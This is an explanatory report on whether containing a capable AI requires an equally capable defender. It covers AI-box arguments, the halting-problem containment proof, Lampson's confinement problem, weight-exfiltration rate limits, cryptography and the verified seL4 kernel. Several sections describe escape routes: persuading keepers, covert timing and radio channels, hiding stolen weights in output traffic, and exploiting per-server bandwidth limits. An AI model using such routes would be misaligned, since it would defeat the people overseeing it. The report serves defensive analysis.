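# Does containing a capable AI require the defender to match its capability?

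## The claim and the terms needed to test it

In AI safety, containment means limiting what an AI system can reach or affect, whatever the system tries to do. It should still work when alignment, the attempt to give a system aims that people can live with, fails. Companies practise containment daily when they use AI agents, which are language models that work in a loop, issuing commands to a computer and reading the results. The company needs some way to keep a bad command from reaching machines other than the one it runs on.

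Many people assume that containment only works if the defender is at least as capable as the system inside, which this report calls the matching claim. Two of the field's best-known researchers said something close to it in 2025. According to Fortune (2025), Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that the only model of a less intelligent thing controlling a more intelligent one is a baby and its mother. He concluded that developers should give AI something like maternal care for people and stop trying to dominate it. Yoshua Bengio's nonprofit LawZero plans a system that estimates the chance that an agent's next action will do harm and blocks the action if the risk is too high. Bengio holds that such a safeguard must be "at least as smart" as the agent it monitors, according to THE Journal's *Nonprofit LawZero to Work Toward Safer, Truthful AI* (2025).

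Hinton was talking about control in general and Bengio about a monitor, so they may have been making different claims. The early statements of the idea differ in the same way.

### Where the claim came from

The nanotechnology researcher Eric Drexler had argued that people could confine superhuman machines physically or by rules, examine their results and use them safely. The mathematician and novelist Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, replied that confinement is "intrinsically impractical". Vinge asked readers to imagine being locked in a house, with limited contact with masters who think a million times more slowly. Over some years of the captive's time, the captive would surely come up with helpful advice that incidentally led to escape. Ten years for the captive would be about five minutes for the masters.

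Vinge called such a captive "weakly superhuman", meaning a mind of human quality that runs fast, and thought a mind of higher quality would be different. This early argument therefore depends on the captive having time to think, and hardly at all on cleverness beyond the human level. The captive also needs its masters to take its advice before it can escape. The masters set the pace of the exchange too, which Vinge did not discuss. A captive with ten years to think between messages can polish each one, but can send only as many as the masters are willing to read.

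In 2002, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes on the dangers of advanced AI, based his argument against containment entirely on the weakness of the human keeper. In a short dialogue, one speaker proposes sealed hardware with a single channel to the programmers. The other concedes that this might hold an AI less able than a human, but says that an AI that thinks faster and better than people would make its keeper want to let it out, however strong the box, because "Humans are not secure". Yudkowsky backed this with role-playing games in which a person played the AI. His argument applies even if the box itself is perfect, but only if the keeper talks with the AI and has the power to open the box.

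In 2010, the philosopher David Chalmers considered a proposal to develop AI inside a simulated world. He called the ideal case, in which nothing gets out of the simulation, a "leakproof" singularity. He argued that this ideal defeats itself, because a system is useless unless someone observes it, and observing it lets information out. Information must also be kept from getting in, since an AI with access to human texts could model the people watching it. Chalmers thought that a system far beyond human level would almost certainly get out if it wanted to. For earlier systems, at or somewhat above human level, he thought that a virtual world with no obvious exit should give people at least some time to study them, and is almost certainly safer than giving them bodies.

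Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) supplied much of the vocabulary. Bostrom sorted the ways of limiting what an AI can do into boxing, incentives, stunting (running it slowly or with limited information) and tripwires that shut it down, a scheme that the reading-group guide *Superintelligence 13* sets out. He also raised a worry that is absent from Yudkowsky's dialogue, that confinement may have holes nobody has thought of. For example, a computer with no network connection or robot arm might still send radio signals by switching its own circuits in the right pattern. A metal mesh around the machine stops the signals, but somebody has to think of it first. For a similar reason, Bostrom doubted that any tripwire designed by humans would hold a full superintelligence. He still recommended physical confinement as an extra precaution, because it is fairly easy to set up, combines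 with other methods and is unlikely to make matters worse.

Brian Clegg, in a review quoted in *Superintelligence 13*, complained that the book largely assumes that containment is impossible and gives too little thought to basics, such as shutting down the power station that feeds the AI. It seems fair to expect the book to argue for that assumption. But shutting off the power only helps if whoever is watching the AI notices in time that there is a reason to do so. *Superintelligence Cannot Be Contained* (2021) later tried to settle whether containment is possible with an argument from computability theory. The reading-group guide raises a separate doubt, that boxing one AI does nothing about the next developer's unboxed one. This doubt is about whether containment is enough, and it would stand even if a defender didn't need to match the AI's capability.

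### What a safe shows

An ordinary safe is a counterexample to the unqualified form of the matching claim, because it has no intelligence and still keeps out intelligent burglars.

Suppose a lock takes three numbers, each from 0 to 99. A burglar who needs ten seconds per combination would take about 116 days to try all million. If guessing is the only option, a brilliant burglar needs as long as a dull one. But suppose the lock has a flaw, and the dial gives slightly whenever any one number is right. The burglar can then find the numbers one at a time, in at most 300 tries, or fifty minutes.

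"Capability" is a loose term that can cover general intelligence, skill at a particular task, and resources such as time and the number of attempts. General intelligence did not help the burglar open the sound lock. Opening the flawed lock depended on skill at finding its flaw, and someone of average intelligence who has worked on dial locks for twenty years may well have more of that skill than a great physicist. A burglar with 116 undisturbed days needs neither intelligence nor skill. General intelligence may help an AI acquire the skill or the resources, but how much it helps has to be settled by evidence. An AI that is better than people at mathematics or conversation is not necessarily better at finding a flaw in a given barrier.

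A safe also depends on the locksmith who designed it and on whoever knows the combination and might give it away. So "the defender" in the matching claim could mean the barrier (any part of the containment that blocks an action, whether software, hardware, a network rule or a physical gap), the builder (whoever designs, configures and patches the barrier) or the overseer (a person or AI system that judges the contained system's actions or outputs while it runs). On the barrier reading, the barrier itself must be as capable as the system it contains. The builder reading allows an unintelligent barrier but requires a builder at least as capable as the contained system, because a more capable system will find what the builder missed. Bostrom's worry about the radio signals fits the builder reading. Vinge and Yudkowsky argued for the overseer reading, and Bengio's remark belongs there too.

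Barriers and overseers both block things, but a barrier applies a rule that somebody fixed beforehand, while an overseer has to judge the case at hand and can be fooled about it. In a set of slides on AI containment, James Babcock writes that "A container's job is to enforce policy". Choosing the policy is separate work. The strictest policy in the slides is to ask the AI only a small number of multiple-choice questions. Five questions with four options each allow 1,024 possible sets of answers. A barrier that lets through only five letters from A to D doesn't need to understand what they mean, though the person who acts on the answers needs some understanding of them.

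### An agent on a rented server

Most of the barriers around today's AI systems are software. Suppose a firm tells an AI agent to fix a bug in its billing program. The language model runs on its developer's machines, but the code it writes runs on a server that the firm rents from a cloud provider. The firm wants that code to reach only the billing program, while the provider has to keep all of the firm's code, whether written by a person or an AI, away from other customers.

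The bottom layer is a physical computer, called the host. The provider runs a hypervisor on it, which is software that divides the host into several simulated computers and keeps them separate. Each simulated computer is a virtual machine with its own operating system, and the firm rents one. The core of an operating system is the kernel, which directly controls memory, files and devices. To use these, other programs must send the kernel requests, known as system calls, which it carries out or refuses. Inside the virtual machine, the firm runs the agent's code in a software container, such as a Docker container. The container limits which files and running programs the code can see, but the code still sends its system calls to the same kernel as everything else in the virtual machine.

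A sandbox is any isolated environment for running untrusted code or an AI agent, so the software container and the virtual machine are both sandboxes, one inside the other.

Outbound network control is a rule about which addresses the agent's code may contact. It works best when enforced from outside the container, where the agent's code cannot edit it. The strict form uses an allowlist. *Glossary* (Kohnfelder, Heymann and Miller, 2022) defines an allowlist as a list of things judged non-malicious, used to block everything else until someone has analyzed it. For the billing job, the list might hold the firm's own code store and one public library of software packages.

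| Barrier | What it separates | What lets code past it |
|---|---|---|
| Software container | The agent's code from the rest of the virtual machine | A flaw in the shared kernel or the container software, or excessive permissions |
| Virtual machine, kept apart by the hypervisor | The firm's simulated computer from the host and from other customers | A flaw in the hypervisor or in the hardware under it, or a bad setting |
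| Outbound network control | The agent's code from outside addresses | A rule left too wide, or an allowed service that passes traffic on |

An escape happens when code inside a sandbox gains access to something outside it that the sandbox should have blocked. If a container runs inside a virtual machine, code that escapes the container is still in the virtual machine and would need a second escape to reach the host. Defense in depth means using several barriers like this, so that the failure of one does not defeat the whole. It protects less against a common-cause failure, in which a single fault or event defeats several layers at once. For example, one stolen administrator's password might let an attacker bypass both the container and the network rules.

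Exfiltration means moving data out of the place where it should stay. The data could be the firm's customer records or, on the developer's machines, the model's own weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Exfiltration may not require an escape if an address on the allowlist will accept the data. It can also use a covert channel, a path that nobody intended to carry information. For instance, one program might alternate between keeping the processor busy and leaving it idle, while a second program on the same host times the slowdowns and reads them as a message.

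### Where barriers fail

The glossary of NIST, the US standards agency, defines an *attack surface* as the points on a system's boundary where an attacker can try to get in, cause an effect or extract data. With containment the attacker starts on the inside, so the attack surface is all the code and services that the contained program can interact with. For the billing agent's code, this includes every system call the container permits and any service that responds at the allowed addresses. The trusted computing base consists of the parts of a system that must work correctly for its security to hold. Here it includes the kernel, the hypervisor and the processor. To reduce hidden flaws, a builder can shrink the attack surface by permitting fewer requests and the trusted computing base by relying on less code.

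Several kinds of failure can occur at these points, and the differences bear on the matching claim. A zero-day is a software flaw that those who could fix it do not yet know about. Discovering one takes skill, luck, or a great many attempts. A known flaw is one that the software's makers are aware of, and often a repair is already available. If an agent gets out through a flaw that the firm should already have patched, the firm lacked diligence more than intelligence. A misconfiguration is a mistake in how someone set up the barrier, rather than a flaw in the code. For example, someone might leave the barrier open or give the container administrator's rights over the whole virtual machine.

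### What would count as evidence

Because the matching claim uses the word "requires", one clear counterexample is enough to refute its strict form. Its proponents could instead make the weaker claim that containment is more likely to fail as the capability gap widens. That version is more plausible but harder to test, because it takes several cases in which the barrier stays the same and the capability of the system inside varies.

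The safe is already a counterexample to the barrier reading as a general rule. It is still an open question whether software can be like a safe, since a sandbox around a working agent has to let so much through. A simple mechanism that holds while capable attackers try hard to get past it would count against the barrier reading. The reading would gain support if fixed mechanisms failed against capable attackers even when the mechanisms had no flaws, and only barriers that reason about the AI they contain held.

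Evidence on the builder reading is harder to interpret, partly because "the builder" is rarely one person. The billing agent's sandbox is the work of processor designers, kernel and hypervisor programmers, the provider's staff and whoever at the firm chose the settings. Together they know far more than any one of them, but one administrator can undo much of their work with a single wrong setting. The strongest evidence for this reading would be repeated zero-day escapes from barriers that competent people had built, checked and kept patched, with more capable systems finding flaws that the builders could not have found in the same time. Escapes through known flaws and misconfigurations would support it only weakly, since a more careful builder of no greater ability would have prevented them. A proof that a barrier blocks every program of a certain kind would count heavily against it, provided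 that the proof's assumptions hold on the real machine, because the proof would cover programs more capable than the people who wrote it. A barrier that survived long and serious attack by systems more capable than its builders would also count heavily against it. A record without escapes is much weaker evidence, because an agent that stayed in its sandbox may never have tried to leave.

Bengio's version is about the overseer, so testing it takes different evidence. We would need to measure how often an overseer of known ability misses harmful actions by a more capable system, and how fast the miss rate rises as the gap between them widens. His version is supported if weaker overseers miss nearly everything once the gap is large, and weakened if they still catch most attempts with a tolerable number of false alarms. The second result is possible because checking an action is often easier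 than devising one. A flawless hypervisor would not settle the question, because Yudkowsky's argument already allowed for a flawless box.

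## What theory says about a weaker party confining a stronger one

In *Superintelligence Cannot Be Contained*, the computer scientist Manuel Alfonseca and five colleagues offered a proof that nobody can contain an AI far more intelligent than people. The core of the proof is sound, but the paper defines containment in a way that requires predicting what the AI will do, and sandboxes and network rules don't require that.

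### The argument from the halting problem

The halting problem is the task of telling, from the text of any program and its input, whether the program will finish or run forever. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no program can do this in every case. If such a checker existed, somebody could use it to write a second program. This program would read the text of any program, check whether that program halts when given its own text, then run forever if the answer is "halts" and stop if the answer is "runs forever". Given its own text, the second program would halt if and only if it didn't halt. That is impossible, so the checker cannot exist.

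Alfonseca and colleagues extend this to harm. They assume a program called Harm, which takes any program and any input and always reports correctly whether running that program on that input would hurt people. For any program T, one can write a new program that runs T and then does something sure to hurt people. T by itself is only a calculation and hurts nobody, so the new program hurts people exactly when T halts. Harm's output for the new program would therefore reveal whether T halts. Since this works for every T, Harm would solve the halting problem, so Harm cannot exist either.

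For example, T might search for an even number above 2 that is not the sum of two primes, and stop if it finds one. To classify the two-step program correctly, Harm would have to settle Goldbach's conjecture, which mathematicians have worked on for well over two centuries.

The paper calls a machine "containable" if some control strategy stops it from acting on the world whenever there is reason to predict harm, and lets it act the rest of the time. A strategy that never made a mistake would need Harm. The paper assumes that a superintelligence could run any program, including the two-step ones, and concludes that no procedure can contain it.

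### Predicting a program and restricting it

The proof does not depend on the AI's intelligence. The Goldbach search is a few lines of code with no intelligence, yet a checker can fail on it as completely as on a superintelligence. Alfonseca seems to accept this. According to Yuan (2021), Alfonseca thinks full control of a human-level AI will also be impossible, and asks whether anyone can control a human being in all circumstances. Nobody can in the paper's sense, but prisons still hold people whose plans the guards can't predict.

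A more intelligent defender would not help either, because the theorem covers every possible checking program, including a superintelligent one. If the theorem ruled out containment, it would rule it out even for defenders far more capable than the AI, so it gives no particular support to the claim that a defender must match the AI's capability.

A barrier can deal with the two-step program by refusing the harmful operation to every program, so that nobody needs to know whether T halts. The proof itself relies on such a barrier when it treats T as harmless, on the grounds that a Turing machine (the standard mathematical model of a computer) is "isolated from the external world". A blanket refusal will also block some harmless uses of the operation, which the paper's definition doesn't allow but people who run sandboxes accept every day. In practice, though, harm is rarely a single operation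 that a builder can name and switch off, since an agent with permission to send email, for example, can use it to do harm.

*How we contain Claude across products*, an engineering post by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, similarly distinguishes supervising what an agent does from limiting what it can do. According to the post, any probabilistic defense misses some cases, but many of the most surprising security failures have occurred in the limits, where Anthropic's engineers have put most of their effort. So a barrier that avoids the halting problem can still fail in ordinary ways.

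*Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, traces the core of the original paper's argument to Henry Gordon Rice, who showed in 1953 that no general procedure can tell whether a program has a given property of behavior. That rules out a checker that works on every program, but engineers study particular programs, and some of those are predictable, such as one that prints "I am not dangerous" and then stops. Similarly, no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement, but Pythagoras' theorem still has a proof.

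Alfonseca and colleagues had anticipated this objection. They argued that methods for restricted classes of programs would not help, because a superintelligence would run arbitrary programs and take the state of the whole world as input. CSER answered that engineers could in principle build an AI that doesn't run arbitrary subroutines, though it is hard to see how that would apply to today's agents, which routinely write and run new programs. CSER also conceded that complex programs may be unpredictable in practice, even if no theorem implies it. This dispute matters for predicting what an AI will do, but not for a barrier that restricts all programs alike.

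The paper makes weaker claims about practice than its title suggests. It acknowledges that a checker could work with an arbitrarily small error rate, as long as the rate is above zero. An earlier version, *Superintelligence Cannot Be Contained* (2016), points out that people run billions of unverified programs and are confident "for all practical purposes" that none will start a catastrophe, though it expresses doubt that this confidence carries over to superintelligence. The Max Planck Society gave the public a stronger message in a press release whose title, *We wouldn’t be able to control superintelligent machines*, goes well beyond the theorem.

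One of the paper's own examples shows that specific cases can be solved even when no general procedure exists. Among simple machines with a given number of internal states, the busy beaver is the one that leaves the most marks on a blank tape before halting. No general procedure can identify busy beavers of every size. According to the paper, about 40 five-state machines were still unresolved in 2016. An online collaboration settled the five-state case in 2024 by working through the machines and proving what each kind would do.

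### Lampson's confinement problem

Computer scientists had a more useful definition of confinement long before this debate. In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) asked how to run an arbitrary program so that it cannot leak what it learns. For example, a customer may want to run somebody else's tax program on private financial records. The program needs the records to do its job, but it might pass them to the program's owner. Some programs might stop working under confinement, but none should be able to leak. This definition covers every program, as the halting argument does, but it doesn't require anyone to predict what a program will do.

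Lampson listed the ways he could think of for a confined program to leak data to its owner. The program could remember the data and hand it over the next time its owner ran it, write it to a file the owner can read, or send the owner a message. It could also hide information in the bill, since the owner has to receive a copy. A standard form of bill would cut this leak to "a few bits or tens of bits", but getting to zero is harder. Finally, the program could use a covert channel, such as its effect on the speed of the machine. That channel is noisy, but with suitable encoding any nonzero effect can carry a message reliably, though it may take a very long time.

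Total isolation, in which the confined program may not call any other program, would stop the leaks. Lampson called this "quite impractical", because even innocent-looking requests to the operating system can carry information. He proposed instead that the customer determine everything the program puts into the bill and the covert channels. For instance, the customer could calculate the bill in advance from a published price list. The operating system would then have to make the program's use of the machine match a specification, by slowing the program down or adding pointless disk activity. This may take considerable resources, so Lampson also mentioned a less demanding option for customers who can tolerate some leakage, which is to limit how much information the covert channels can carry.

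Steven Lipner agreed in a 1975 reply that the problem was lost performance. According to lecture slides from Purdue University, he found that builders could block leaks through files and bills with little loss of efficiency, but that closing the covert channel seemed to impose an "unreasonable performance penalty".

If the customer fixes the bill beforehand, a program can't leak more information through it by being more intelligent. Intelligence matters for channels that the builder hasn't listed. Lampson thought the number of channels was "surprisingly large, but certainly not infinite", and doubted that any rigorous method would find them all in a system of even moderate complexity. Bostrom raised the same worry about radio signals four decades later, and it favors the builder reading of the matching claim. A covert channel also needs a receiver, which is some comfort to the builder. Lampson's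 program had its owner as a receiver, but a contained AI might not have one. Another copy of the same model running on the same machine could be a receiver.

### What a few bits can do

Limiting the amount of output also limits the sender's influence, however intelligent the sender is. A message of n bits is one of at most 2^n possible messages, so the sender's choice can lead to at most 2^n different results. Intelligence helps the sender choose among the messages but can't add to their number. The answers to Babcock's five multiple-choice questions carry two bits each, or ten in all, which gives the 1,024 possible sets of answers.

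The same count limits how much more a clever sender can raise the risk of disaster than a random one. Suppose people would act on ten random bits exactly as they would on the AI's answers, and that doing so would lead to disaster with a probability of one in a billion. Each of the 1,024 possible random messages is equally likely, so if any one of them carried a risk above 1,024 in a billion, the average would exceed one in a billion. No sender can therefore raise the risk above about one in a million by choosing the message.

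The bound gives no protection if a random answer is already dangerous. Say engineers ask an AI whether a cracked dam will hold, and will evacuate the valley only if it says no. The answer is a single bit, but the wrong one could kill thousands of people. A coin toss would give the wrong answer half the time, and a hostile AI could give it every time. The engineers can't learn how much harm one well-chosen message could do by counting messages, because the harm depends on what they asked and what they will do based on the reply.

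Larger messages weaken the bound quickly, because each extra bit doubles the number of possibilities. A page of 3,000 characters, at eight bits each, is one of 2^24,000 possible pages, a number with more than 7,000 digits. Small messages also add up, since ten bits a day is 3,650 bits a year. The count has to include everything the recipient can notice. If the AI chooses when to reply, and the recipient can tell a thousand delays apart, the delay alone carries almost ten bits. Releasing every answer at a fixed time, which is Lampson's remedy for covert channels, removes those bits.

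These limits suit an "oracle", an AI that only answers questions. In 2012, Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom analyzed ways of controlling an oracle and concluded that it might be safer than an unrestricted AI but could still be dangerous. *Superintelligence Cannot Be Contained* cites Yudkowsky's role-playing games as evidence that an oracle that gives open-ended answers could manipulate the people who question it. It also mentions a stricter proposal by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy to allow only yes-or-no answers.

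With a yes-or-no oracle, people can decide in advance what they will do on each answer and check that both outcomes are acceptable, which they can't do for an essay. Counting the possible answers doesn't show whether a very short message could persuade its reader to do something else, because that depends on how people respond. But the stricter limit makes the oracle less useful. One bit is enough to choose which of two drugs to test first, where a wrong answer would waste one trial, but a design for a new drug takes far more. The limit doesn't help with the billing agent on its rented server, because the agent's whole job is to send out programs.

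Lampson's rules also require a confined program to be "memoryless", meaning that it keeps nothing from one use to the next. Erasing an oracle's memory after every answer would make it harder for the oracle to spread a plan over many answers, although the people asking might carry some of the plan forward in their next question.

### Slowing the theft of a model

A limit on output protects a large amount of data better than a small one. The weights of a leading AI model are very large, and a thief or a runaway model would need nearly all of them. Suppose they take up 2 terabytes and the network lets out 1 megabyte per second. Copying them would take about 23 days. At 100 megabytes per second, it would take less than six hours.

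A more intelligent thief can't speed up the line, but could reduce how much has to go through it. Storing each weight less precisely might shrink the file to a quarter of its size, with some loss of quality, and cut the 23 days to under six. A builder can also make the mistake of limiting each server instead of the total. If 10,000 servers may each send 1 megabyte per second, together they can send the whole model in 200 seconds. Even a limit on the total doesn't protect small secrets such as passwords, which get through in a tiny fraction of a second.

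A company that sells access to a model must also let the model's answers out. A service that produces a million tokens per second, each about four characters of text, sends out roughly 4 megabytes per second, which is more than the whole allowance in the example. If somebody could hide data in 1% of that traffic, stealing the weights would take about a year and a half. The weights might be out of date by then, depending on how fast better models arrive.

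Anthropic began using such limits in 2025. *Activating ASL-3 protections*, published that May, announced "preliminary egress bandwidth controls" as part of a stricter set of safeguards called AI Safety Level 3. These controls restrict the flow of data out of the places where the weights are kept, and because the weights are large, stealing them takes longer. Anthropic expected the limits eventually to become low enough that even a thief who had broken into much of the rest of its systems would find it very hard to copy the weights before being noticed. The announcement did not give the rate. The full report on the safeguards called the control "experimental" and described it as a step towards networks with no outside connection, should those become necessary.

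In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic wrote that the limits make copying "multi-terabyte model weights" slower and easier to detect. But the report counts the extra security around the weights as only a weak mitigating factor against a model that copies itself out. It also says the safeguards aren't meant to stop some attackers, including states with new chains of zero-day attacks and insiders with lasting access to the weights. The August report still lists the limits among its ten controls, according to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's commentary. Anthropic blacked out caveats on six of the ten without showing which six, so outsiders can't tell how well the limits work.

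Full isolation has progressed more slowly. In May 2026, Anthropic wrote in its safety roadmap that it was skeptical isolated networks would be feasible within one or two years. By October it had built prototypes to measure how much isolation would reduce productivity, and it planned to run some models in isolated environments "in the near future". It had also built a prototype that checks whether a model's outputs come from a particular set of weights. This check could leave less room to hide stolen data in the outputs.

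The 23 days help only if someone notices the copying and stops it. Enforcing the limit with network equipment requires no understanding of AI. Investigating strange traffic takes some skill, but a slow line gives investigators weeks to do it.

### Two kinds of secrecy

Weaker parties have long used cryptography to keep secrets from stronger ones. It provides two kinds of barrier, one that no amount of computing power can break and one that people only believe is too hard to break.

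The one-time pad is an unbreakable cipher. Suppose two people who want to exchange a secret yes or no toss a coin beforehand, and only they see how it lands. If it lands heads, the sender will send the true answer, and if it lands tails, the opposite. The recipient knows how the coin landed and can work out the true answer. An eavesdropper who sees "yes" learns nothing, because the coin made "yes" equally likely whichever answer was true. A longer message needs one toss for every bit. An eavesdropper with unlimited computing power could list every possible message of the right length, but would have no reason to prefer one to another.

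Claude Shannon proved this in the 1940s, and the proof covers every eavesdropper, including a superintelligence. It is a clear counterexample to the strict form of the builder reading, because ordinary people can build something that a far more capable opponent cannot break. The proof holds only if the coin is fair, the tosses stay secret, and nobody uses a toss twice. If the same toss covers two answers, the eavesdropper can see whether the answers agree. A clever opponent would try to get the key from the people who hold it instead of attacking the message.

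The pad's key has to be as long as everything it will ever protect, and somebody has to deliver it in secret. Most systems therefore use ciphers with short keys. A 128-bit key has 2^128 possible values, or about 3.4 × 10^38. A computer that tried 10^18 keys per second would need about 10^13 years to try them all, hundreds of times the age of the universe. These ciphers resemble the sound lock on the safe, but nobody has proved that an attacker has to guess the key. People trust them because decades of attempts to find a shortcut have failed.

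In 2026 AI models began finding shortcuts for attacking cryptography. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) describes two attacks that researchers found using a model called Claude Mythos Preview. One significantly weakens HAWK, a proposed digital signature method designed to resist quantum computers. The other is a better attack on a cut-down form of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. The cut-down form has seven rounds of scrambling, according to eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Says Claude Found New Attacks on HAWK and Reduced-Round AES*, while the full cipher with a 128-bit key has ten. Neither result affected any system in use.

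In a more serious joint announcement on December 5, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said that, while testing unreleased models, each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies say the weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics and "have always existed". They are not an immediate threat to the public and don't affect the newer US standards for post-quantum cryptography, which rest on different mathematics. Both companies have still moved up their own switch to those standards, from several years away to the first half of 2027. Three days earlier, eight companies including Apple, Google and Microsoft had backed the US government's call for a faster switch, in Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026).

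This is good evidence for the builder reading, at least for barriers that rest on assumed difficulty. The models found something in existing cryptography that its designers and reviewers had missed. It is harder to judge how much security has been lost, because the companies named no algorithms and are withholding their methods. A shortcut can be a great discovery and still leave a cipher safe in practice. Searching for a 128-bit key would still take about ten million years if a shortcut made the search a million times faster.

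The defenders learned of the problem early because they had the capable models and used them to look for weaknesses. They can also respond by moving to cryptography that does not share those weaknesses, which does not require them to be better mathematicians than the models. But the replacement also relies on problems that are assumed to be hard, and HAWK was a candidate for this kind of replacement. The cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted by Willison (2026), thought in July that there could be no better time for AI to become good at breaking codes, since the world was already changing its ciphers. Green made an exception for the case where AI undermines "all of our hard problems altogether", although the one-time pad would remain secure even then.

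### Checking a stronger party's claims

Theorists have shown that a weak verifier can often check a much stronger prover by asking questions that the prover can't predict. The 2016 version of *Superintelligence Cannot Be Contained* includes a cartoon whose caption describes people who have to take their fourth AI's word because they can't build a more powerful one. They could use this method to check some of its claims.

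Suppose a color-blind woman holds two balls that look the same to her, and a man with normal sight says that their colors differ. She puts them behind her back, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, shows them again and asks whether she swapped them. He can always tell if the colors differ, but if the balls are identical he has to guess and will be right half the time, so his chance of being right twenty times in a row is less than one in a million. Greater intelligence would not improve his odds, provided that he can't see the coin or the swap and that neither ball has a mark, such as a scratch, that he could use to tell them apart.

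In an interactive proof, an honest prover can convince the verifier of a true claim, and no prover, however powerful, has more than a small chance of convincing her of a false one. Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff introduced the idea in 1985. In 1990 Adi Shamir, building on work by others, showed that a verifier with a modest amount of time can check any claim that a computer could settle with a modest amount of memory, even if settling it would take the computer longer than the age of the universe. ("Modest" here means growing no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem.) For example, a player who could never work out a complicated board game could still check a far stronger player's claim that the side that moves first can force a win within a set number of moves.

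The method establishes only the claim being tested. The woman learns that the man can tell the balls apart, but not that one of them is red or that he is honest about anything else.

The same limit applies to AI's results in cryptography. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), from Green's blog Cryptography Engineering, points out that a complete break like the one on HAWK is very easy to verify, because anyone can run the code and see whether it recovers the keys. A small speedup like the one on AES is harder to confirm. A computer can check a formal proof of it, but it often takes a human expert to tell whether the statement being proved means what people think it means.

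Nobody knows how to state "this AI will not harm anyone" precisely enough for a verifier of this kind to check. It is much easier to state precisely that "this program cannot write to memory outside its own area", and researchers have proved claims like that about real operating system kernels.

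## Isolation software proved correct

One flaw in an operating system kernel can break the isolation between all the programs that run on it. Programmers generally assume that any large program has flaws. *seL4* (Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues, 2009) reports a computer-checked proof that the C code of one small kernel always follows its specification.

seL4 is a microkernel, which means it does as little as possible. It manages memory, switches between programs and passes messages, and leaves device drivers and file systems to ordinary programs. This keeps it to 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly.

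### How the proof works

The specification describes, in formal logic, what the kernel does in response to each request, but not how. For example, when the kernel chooses which program to run next, the specification lets it pick any that is ready. A more detailed description adds an order of priority and a set of queues to search. The C code implements those queues in the computer's memory. The team proved that the detailed description follows the specification and that the C code follows the detailed description.

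Both proofs match states of the code to states of the specification. Suppose the code is in state s and the specification is in a matching state σ. The team had to show that whenever the code can step from s to s′, the specification can step from σ to some σ′ that matches s′. If the code and specification match at the start, they still match after any number of steps, so the code never does anything that the specification forbids.

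The proof assumes almost nothing about the programs that run on the kernel. Between requests, they may change anything they can access in any way, so the proof covers every program, whether "benign, buggy, or malicious". The halting problem is therefore no obstacle, because the proof doesn't depend on predicting what a program will do. It covers even a superintelligent program, since it can only make the same requests as any other.

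The proof was 200,000 lines long and took about 20 person-years, of which 9 went into general tools and 11 into the proof of seL4 itself. Designing and writing the kernel took only 2.2 person-years. Klein and colleagues expected the proof for a second kernel of this kind to take about 6 person-years. Changes also took a lot of work to verify. One new feature that added less than 5% to the code took about a person-year.

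Student projects and work on a second version of the kernel had exposed 16 defects in the C code before its verification began in earnest. Verification found another 144. Many were typos or misreadings of the specification, but these were often serious enough to crash the kernel or open a security hole. Skilled people had written this small kernel with great care, so large unverified kernels seem likely to contain many more defects.

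Klein and colleagues concede that a cynic could call this a proof that the code has exactly the same bugs as the specification. They reply that the specification is a third the size of the code and uses simpler concepts, so people can reason about it more easily. They also list what they assumed to be correct: the compiler, the assembly code, 1,200 lines of startup code, the management of the processor's caches (small, fast memories that hold recently used data) and the hardware. For one Arm architecture, a later proof removed the need to trust the compiler by showing that the finished machine code matches the C code.

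### Integrity and confidentiality

A kernel could match its specification and still fail to keep programs apart if the specification let them interfere with each other. Later proofs ruled this out for suitable settings. *Formally Verified Software in the Real World*, an article by seL4's developers, explains these proofs in terms of a policy that lists what each component of a system may do to each of the others.

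The integrity theorem is that no component can change data that the policy doesn't allow it to change, whatever it does or requests. If a component's only right is to send messages to a second component, then outside itself it can change only the second component's message buffer and whether the second component is still waiting. A companion theorem is that no component can acquire more rights than the policy gives it.

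Confidentiality is harder to define. If the policy allows no information to flow from one component to a second, the second must observe exactly the same things in any two runs that differ only in the first component's secret. The proof covers messages, shared memory and hidden storage inside the kernel, but not timing.

Both theorems depend on the assumptions of the original proof, and confidentiality needs stricter settings than integrity. For years, confidentiality required a fixed timetable, built into the kernel, that gave each group of programs a set amount of time for as long as the system ran. Otherwise a program that finished early could let the next one start early, and the early start would reveal information to it. Lampson's customer solves the same problem in much the same way, by working out the bill in advance.

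This strictness made the theorem hard to use in practice, according to Proofcraft (2026), a company that works on the seL4 proofs. In June 2026, Proofcraft delivered a verified change that lets a system switch between timetables, for instance with longer turns while virtual machines start up. It completed the confidentiality proof for 64-bit Arm processors only that August, because each processor architecture requires repeating much of the work.

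### The helicopter test

The best-known attack on a system built around seL4 took place in HACMS, a program of the US military research agency DARPA. The target was Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a full-sized helicopter that can fly itself. In 2013 a professional red team broke into the original version and could have crashed it or sent it anywhere.

Boeing's engineers then rebuilt the software on the mission computer, which communicates with the ground and handles the camera. A separate computer flies the aircraft. The engineers moved the old software into a virtual machine on top of seL4, split it into parts with narrow channels between them, and rewrote the most sensitive parts as small separate programs. The camera software stayed in a virtual machine running ordinary Linux, which everyone expected to have security flaws.

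The red team received all the code and documentation, along with full administrator's rights inside the camera's virtual machine, but failed to break out into the rest of the system. Accounts differ on how long it had. According to DARPA's *HACMS*, a case study, the team spent six weeks attacking from outside and got access to the camera's partition only after that had failed. In an account published by Big Think, the team had six weeks to break out of the partition. The engineers later repeated the attack in flight with two test pilots on board. It compromised some subsystems but did not affect the safety of the flight.

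This test resembles AI containment more closely than most security tests do, because the attackers started on the inside and knew nearly everything the builders knew. The kernel theorems explain why the attackers failed, which makes the result stronger evidence than one team's failure over a few weeks would otherwise be. DARPA's claim that the hackers were "mathematically guaranteed" to remain stuck is too strong, because seL4's developers describe the link between their theorems and the security of the whole aircraft as informal. The attackers could also still send false data from the camera to the program that manages the mission, so that program had to check whatever it received.

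### Where the guarantee stops

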